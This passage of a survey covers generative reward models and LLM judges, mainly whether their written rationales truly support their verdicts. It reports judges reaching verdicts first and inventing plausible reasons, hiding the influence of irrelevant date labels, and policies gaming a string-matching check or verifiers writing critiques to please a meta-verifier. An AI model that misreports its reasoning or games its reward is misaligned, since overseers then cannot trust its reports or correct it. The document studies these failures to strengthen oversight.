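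The findings about size are less vulnerable to this problem, though they also rely on the Gold ratings. Increasing the judge's size kept improving the policy even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the 14B direct judge did best of the five sizes. Among the reasoning judges, however, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one, with highest ratings of 1,507 and 1,451. Across all the direct runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of about 176.

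### Checking against a reference answer

Judging is easier when the judge can see a correct answer. Much reinforcement learning in maths uses a program to compare the policy's final answer with a stored one, but many questions have answers that a program can't match. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of the maths problems in its data had a single numerical answer. Of the exam questions from many subjects, 45.4% suited a rule-based check.

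They replaced the program with a direct GenRM that reads the question, the last step of the policy's solution and the reference answer, then writes whether the two answers match. The binary reward is the written verdict, 1 or 0. The soft reward uses the probability of the verdict token:

$$r = \begin{cases} p(1) & \text{if the verdict is 1} \\ 1 - p(0) & \text{if the verdict is 0} \end{cases}$$

If nearly all the probability is on the two verdict tokens, both lines give about the same number, the probability of a match.

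Su and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter verifier without human labels. They first trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, then fine-tuned the verifier on the judge's 160,000 judgements. These cover answers from every stage of the policy's training, including badly formatted ones, so the verifier was trained on the kinds of answers that a policy writes as it changes.

The table shows the percentage of questions that a 7B policy answered correctly after training with three related reinforcement learning algorithms. The maths questions come from Chinese schools, and the others are college-level questions in at least 48 subjects.

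| Algorithm | Maths: program | Maths: verifier, binary → soft | Other subjects: program | Other subjects: verifier, binary → soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 57.2 | 62.5 → 62.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 → 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 56.5 | 62.0 → 61.3 | 25.0 | 29.1 → 29.0 |
| RLOO | 58.5 | 63.0 → 62.9 | 26.3 | 28.1 → 30.0 |

The verifier beat the program in every case. The soft reward made almost no difference in maths, where a match is usually obvious and the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In the other subjects, it helped with two of the three algorithms. This suggests that a graded probability is useful mainly when the judgement is uncertain, even when a reference answer is available.

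The verifier's advantage grew as the number of training questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000. In the other subjects, the score of the policy trained with the program's rewards fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while the score of the policy trained with the verifier's binary reward rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. The fall may have occurred because the program looks for the reference text inside an answer, a test that is easy to pass by accident or by trickery.

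Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier's teacher model, also graded the final answers. That could favour policies trained with the verifier, although its grades agreed closely with those of GPT-4o.

Su and colleagues leave open whether a verifier needs to reason when it only has to compare two answers. In *SLMJURY*, quick verdicts often did better than reasoned ones at this task in maths. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had earlier trained a reference-based reward model for its language model Kimi k1.5. According to Su and colleagues, this maths reward model benefited from written reasoning but needed about 800,000 training examples for maths alone.

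### A shopping agent on Taobao

Reference answers are of little use to a shopping assistant, since the right recommendation depends on the customer. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *E-GenRM*, built a reward model for such an assistant at Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. It reads the customer's history and two possible replies, writes a list of weighted criteria, and gives each reply a score on each criterion. A program adds up the weighted scores, without using token probabilities:

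$$s = \sum_k w_k v_k$$

Suppose price has a weight of 0.5, battery life 0.3 and brand 0.2. A reply with scores of 8, 6 and 9 gets a total of 7.6, and one with scores of 8, 9 and 4 gets 7.5. The totals can distinguish between two acceptable replies, and the individual scores show where each one lost points.

To build the training data, Sun and colleagues traced customers' purchases back through a month of searches, comparisons and questions, and had a language model rewrite these actions as conversations with an assistant. The preferred reply at each point is the one that fits what the customer did next. At the final step, for example, the choice is between the product the customer bought and a similar one they had considered.

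On 373 test cases labelled by experts, the 27-billion-parameter version of E-GenRM chose the better reply 82.6% of the time, with a case counted as correct only if the model was right in both orders. Its accuracy rose to 87.4% when it could look up product information and reviews. The best prompted judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 80.4%. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same network and trained on the same preferences reached 66.2%, but it was probably a weak baseline, since the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 76.9% without any training on this shopping data. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, E-GenRM had also learned from evaluations written by GPT-5.6-Sol.

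Sun and colleagues then used E-GenRM to train Taobao's assistant, which handles more than 100,000 requests a day. For comparison, they also trained it using Gemini 3.8 Flash as the reward model, after calibrating Gemini against expert judgements. Both runs used the same starting policy, tasks and amount of training. A separate in-house model scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Before training | Gemini as judge | E-GenRM as judge |
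|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.653 | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| DPO | 0.653 | 0.686 | 0.705 |

Training with either judge improved the assistant considerably, and the choice of judge mattered much less. E-GenRM's lead with GRPO was 0.013, compared with a total gain of 0.075.

The assistant trained with E-GenRM then served real customers in a 14-day randomised test. The share of conversations that gave effective help rose by 1.39 percentage points (p = 0.043), and the satisfaction rate rose by 2.33 points (p = 0.008). This is rare evidence that training with a generative reward model can improve a product in use. But Sun and colleagues don't say how they trained the assistant in the control group, so we can't tell whether another reward model would have done as well. The slowest responses also became about 18% faster. A better reward doesn't obviously explain this, so the two assistants may have differed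 in other ways.

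## Whether the written reasoning supports the verdict

E-GenRM's scores for each criterion show a person where a reply lost points. Developers often say that readable judgements like these help human oversight, because a person can inspect the reasons for a reward as well as its size. How useful the reasons are depends on whether the verdict is right, whether the reasons are correct, and whether they produced the verdict. A judge can choose the better answer and give false reasons for it, or give true reasons that had no influence on its choice. Preference benchmarks measure only whether the verdict is right.

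In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, two judges reach the same correct verdict for very different reasons. A user asks for ads for something called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance, with a "count limit 100". Human experts preferred answer B. They objected that A uses hashtags, exceeds 100 characters and never names Tips, and noted that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 made three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini made none of them, but praised B's emoji and clear labels and credited B for stating that its ads were under 100 characters.

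### Why training leaves the reasons open

Filtering and reinforcement learning both select rationales by whether their verdicts are correct, so they favour careful checking only if it reaches the right verdict more often than a shortcut does. If the longer or tidier answer usually wins in the training data, a judge can get most of the reward by choosing answers by length and layout and then writing a plausible rationale about quality.

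Showing the rationale writer the answer can also encourage shortcuts, as Liu and colleagues saw in hinted critiques. *JPO* (2026), which trains a model to predict criminal judgments, reports that a teacher model that knew the court's decision wrote explanations that began with the decision and worked backward. Knowing the answer does less harm if the writer still has to reason toward it. When a prompt made the teacher reason forward from the facts, sentencing predictions improved, and the trained model became much more likely to change its prediction in the legally expected direction when the researchers edited the facts of a case.

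### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how many of the reasons people give for their preferences also appear in a judge's reasoning. Its data come from HelpSteer3, in which experts explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped the vague ones, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven points. The judge lists its five most important reasons before its verdict, and another language model matches them one to one with the human points. The judge's rationale consistency is the average share of human points that its reasons match.

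The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. The verdicts of o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Changing the model that did the matching hardly affected the scores.

A score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are false. Five reasons can't cover seven human points, and a second expert would probably choose some different ones. The human points can also be debatable. In the ads example, "count limit 100" might refer to words, and A's four ads total only about 65 words. If so, o3 got credit for making the same mistake as the experts.

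In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead count how often a right verdict comes with a rationale that misses the decisive reason. Gemini 3 Pro compares each rationale with a reference. It compiled the HelpSteer3 references from several people's reviews, but wrote those for two other benchmarks itself after seeing which answer had won, so those may reflect the same hindsight as training rationales. The table gives the HelpSteer3 results in percent.

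| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 75.1 | 32.9 |
| RRM, 32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for the verdict | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 |

The second column is a percentage of the correct verdicts only. The judges' accuracy differs by less than 5 points, but their rates of unsound reasons range from 12% to 59%. Some of the rationales counted as unsound may be valid but different from the reference. Lai and colleagues consider this a minor problem because strong models rarely fail the test, but those models may pass because they reason like Gemini.

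They also conclude that thinking before answering reduces unsound reasons. This holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B, but on all three benchmarks DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsound reasons more often with thinking than without (29.5% against 24.9% on HelpSteer3).

### What a reward for the verdict does to the reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on a separate creative writing set. The judge's reasons became vaguer and focused more on style, and the share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. The figures fit this explanation but don't show whether the judge chose before writing its reasons.

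Lai and colleagues found the same decline in their 14B judge, but not consistently in the 8B one. After training on verdicts, the smaller judge's rate of unsound reasons fell from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and rose by 1 to 2 points on the other two benchmarks. Neither study found that a verdict reward made the reasons much better.

### Rewarding agreement with human reasons

One remedy is to reward the reasons as well as the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a combined reward, which is higher for a correct verdict when the reasons match people's. This raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 to 0.37 and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. On creative writing, which was unfamiliar to the model, consistency reached only 0.25, compared with the untrained model's 0.24, so the reward prevented the decline but brought little improvement.

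Verdicts improved too. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a 14B judge scored 82.9% with this reward and 76.8% with the verdict reward alone. A 30B judge scored 84.6% and 80.3%. A policy trained with the 30B judge scored 69.1% on Arena Hard's creative writing tasks, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only judge.

Lai and colleagues trained judges with a stricter reward, which is 1 if the verdict is right and a checking model accepts the rationale, and 0 otherwise. They then used different judges to train a Qwen3-8B policy and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks. The 14B judge trained with the stricter reward raised the policy's average from 53.9 to 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the judge trained on verdicts alone and 59.1 for the prompted judge, which had no training.

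They also argue that sound reasons predict the quality of the policy far better than accuracy does. The share of HelpSteer3 comparisons with both a right verdict and a sound rationale had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. Most of this gap comes from one judge, RRM, whose policy collapsed during training. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 for the combined measure and 0.81 for accuracy. The collapse is still informative because RRM's reasons predicted it and its accuracy did not, but one case can't establish a general rule.

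Few datasets include people's reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, therefore used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques to help train a judge on another 48,000 without them. One helper model learns from the critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with these three marks, the score is

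$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose the judge gets three of five points right, omits one and misstates one. The score is 6/9, or 0.67. If the judge had omitted the misstated point as well, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is right.

When every sampled judgement of a comparison is wrong, the judge revises one critique using the marked points, but is not told which answer won. This makes it less likely to just switch its verdict and invent reasons for the new one, although the points themselves may reveal the winner.

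Across seven benchmarks, a judge built on Google's Gemma 3 12B and trained with a bonus for critique quality averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for one trained on verdicts alone. Removing the bonus raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. A judge trained with a simpler reward for consistency with human rationales averaged 66.6%, slightly below the verdict-only judge, but it could use only the 12,000 comparisons that had critiques. Human rationales apparently help most when a method can extend them to comparisons that lack them.

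### Checking the critique itself

Matching people's reasons is an indirect test of correctness. In mathematics, a checker can look directly for the errors that a critique reports. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of proofs, which they call a verifier. It lists the problems in a proof and scores the proof 1, 0.5 or 0. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. The verifier's first reward was

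$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where s′ is its score and s the mathematician's. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it assumes what it sets out to prove. A verifier that overlooks this but invents an algebra mistake, and scores the proof 0, earns the full reward.

Shao and colleagues added a second judge, a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems reported in the verifier's critique exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded critiques to train it. The verifier's reward is then the product of the score reward, the meta-verifier's grade and a check on format. If the meta-verifier recognises that the algebra mistake is invented and gives the critique 0, the verifier's reward is 0, even though its score is right.

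The average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Measuring only score accuracy would have missed this improvement. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the final grades, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier grades highly.

Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, and they used this difference to label new proofs automatically. The verifier writes several critiques of each proof, and several meta-verifications vote on whether each critique that reports a problem is valid. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are judged valid, the proof gets that score. If none of the reported problems is confirmed, it gets a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels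 entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Omissions are harder to catch than invented claims. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed steps from sound chains of reasoning and found that language models systematically overrated how complete the remaining steps were. For proofs, the score reward partly makes up for this weakness, since a verifier that misses a serious flaw will usually give the wrong score. There is no such safeguard when a judge compares two essays, because it can miss the decisive difference and still pick the winner.

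### Whether the rationale produced the verdict

A critique may be correct without having influenced the verdict. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model that sees only text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. The same limit applies to a meta-verifier or a human reader. Researchers can find out what influenced a verdict only by changing a possible influence and checking whether the verdict changes.

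In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. They labelled each text with when it was written or who wrote it, which should not matter, and varied the labels. On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 percentage points. Neither model mentioned the labels in any of its explanations.

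With only 100 pairs, the smaller shifts in the study, of 3 to 7 points, could be due to chance. The response format put the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have produced the verdict. The experiment shows that an explanation written after the verdict can omit a strong influence on it, but not how often this happens when the judge reasons first.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran similar tests on summaries, with true labels, swapped labels and meaningless badges. They found that the explanation shifted substantially to suit the label even in cases where the verdict stayed the same. In their remedy, the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, before it states any preference. It can't edit the notes afterwards and must score the summaries from them alone. This made its judgements markedly more stable, though stability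 under irrelevant labels is only part of what a faithful explanation requires.

Another test changes the facts that a rationale cites. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) studies models that decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied. GPT-4.1, the most responsive of the ordinary prompted models, changed its decision in 65.0% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 59.5%. A clinician found only about 80% of a sample of the edits valid. Even if every change by GPT-4.1 followed a valid edit, it would have changed its decision after only about 81% of the valid edits, and something other than the stated reasons must have led it to reject the patient in the rest.

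Researchers can also remove the rationale, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did by asking judges for only their verdicts. Most judges became less consistent, and Qwen3-30B's consistency on hard comparisons worsened by 52%, but a few of the strongest models stayed about as consistent or improved slightly. Writing a rationale evidently affects many verdicts, though this test can't show whether the effect comes from the rationale's content or from the extra computation.

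Trained judges differ in how much the rationale affects their scores. TRACT's first model made much larger errors with its own rationales than with GPT-4's, so the rationale clearly influenced its ratings. But the score from Liu and colleagues' scoring layer barely depended on the critique, so a reader would learn little about that model's score from a fluent critique.

Even when the verdict follows from the rationale, the model may have chosen the verdict before it started writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of language models that answer questions. The probes could predict a model's final answer before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing the internal state toward a different answer changed the model's answer, and the written reasoning sometimes included made-up facts that supported the new one. The tests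 did not involve judges, but a judge that has already chosen a winner could write its rationale in the same way.

Probes can also recover information that a judge's verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on comparisons in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts agreed with people 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on the judges' internal states and human labels reached 84.6%. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%. They stress that finding information inside a judge doesn't prove that the judge used it. A probe therefore can't confirm a rationale by itself, but it can show that a wrong verdict need not come from missing knowledge.

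### What a person can do with a rationale

A rationale is most useful to a human overseer when it makes claims that the overseer can check. It is easy to confirm that the first ad in answer A has 119 characters, but hard to confirm that B is "more engaging". So when verdict-only training makes the reasons vaguer, the rationales become less useful to the overseer, even if accuracy doesn't drop. Rationales that cite evidence also let a person find a faulty judgement without evaluating both answers from scratch.

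Explanations may also help people predict a model's behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with language models standing in for users. The stand-ins predicted a model's answers to altered questions better after reading its explanations, and the weaker stand-in improved much more than the stronger one. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than chains of thought, so an explanation can help with prediction even if the model did not use it to reach the answer.

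However, an overseer can't assume that a rationale includes everything that influenced the verdict. In the experiment with dates, none of the explanations showed any sign of the bias, but swapping the labels would have revealed it quickly. Judges can also reward answers with no real content, so an overseer needs to read some of the highest-scoring answers as well as the judge's reasons for them.
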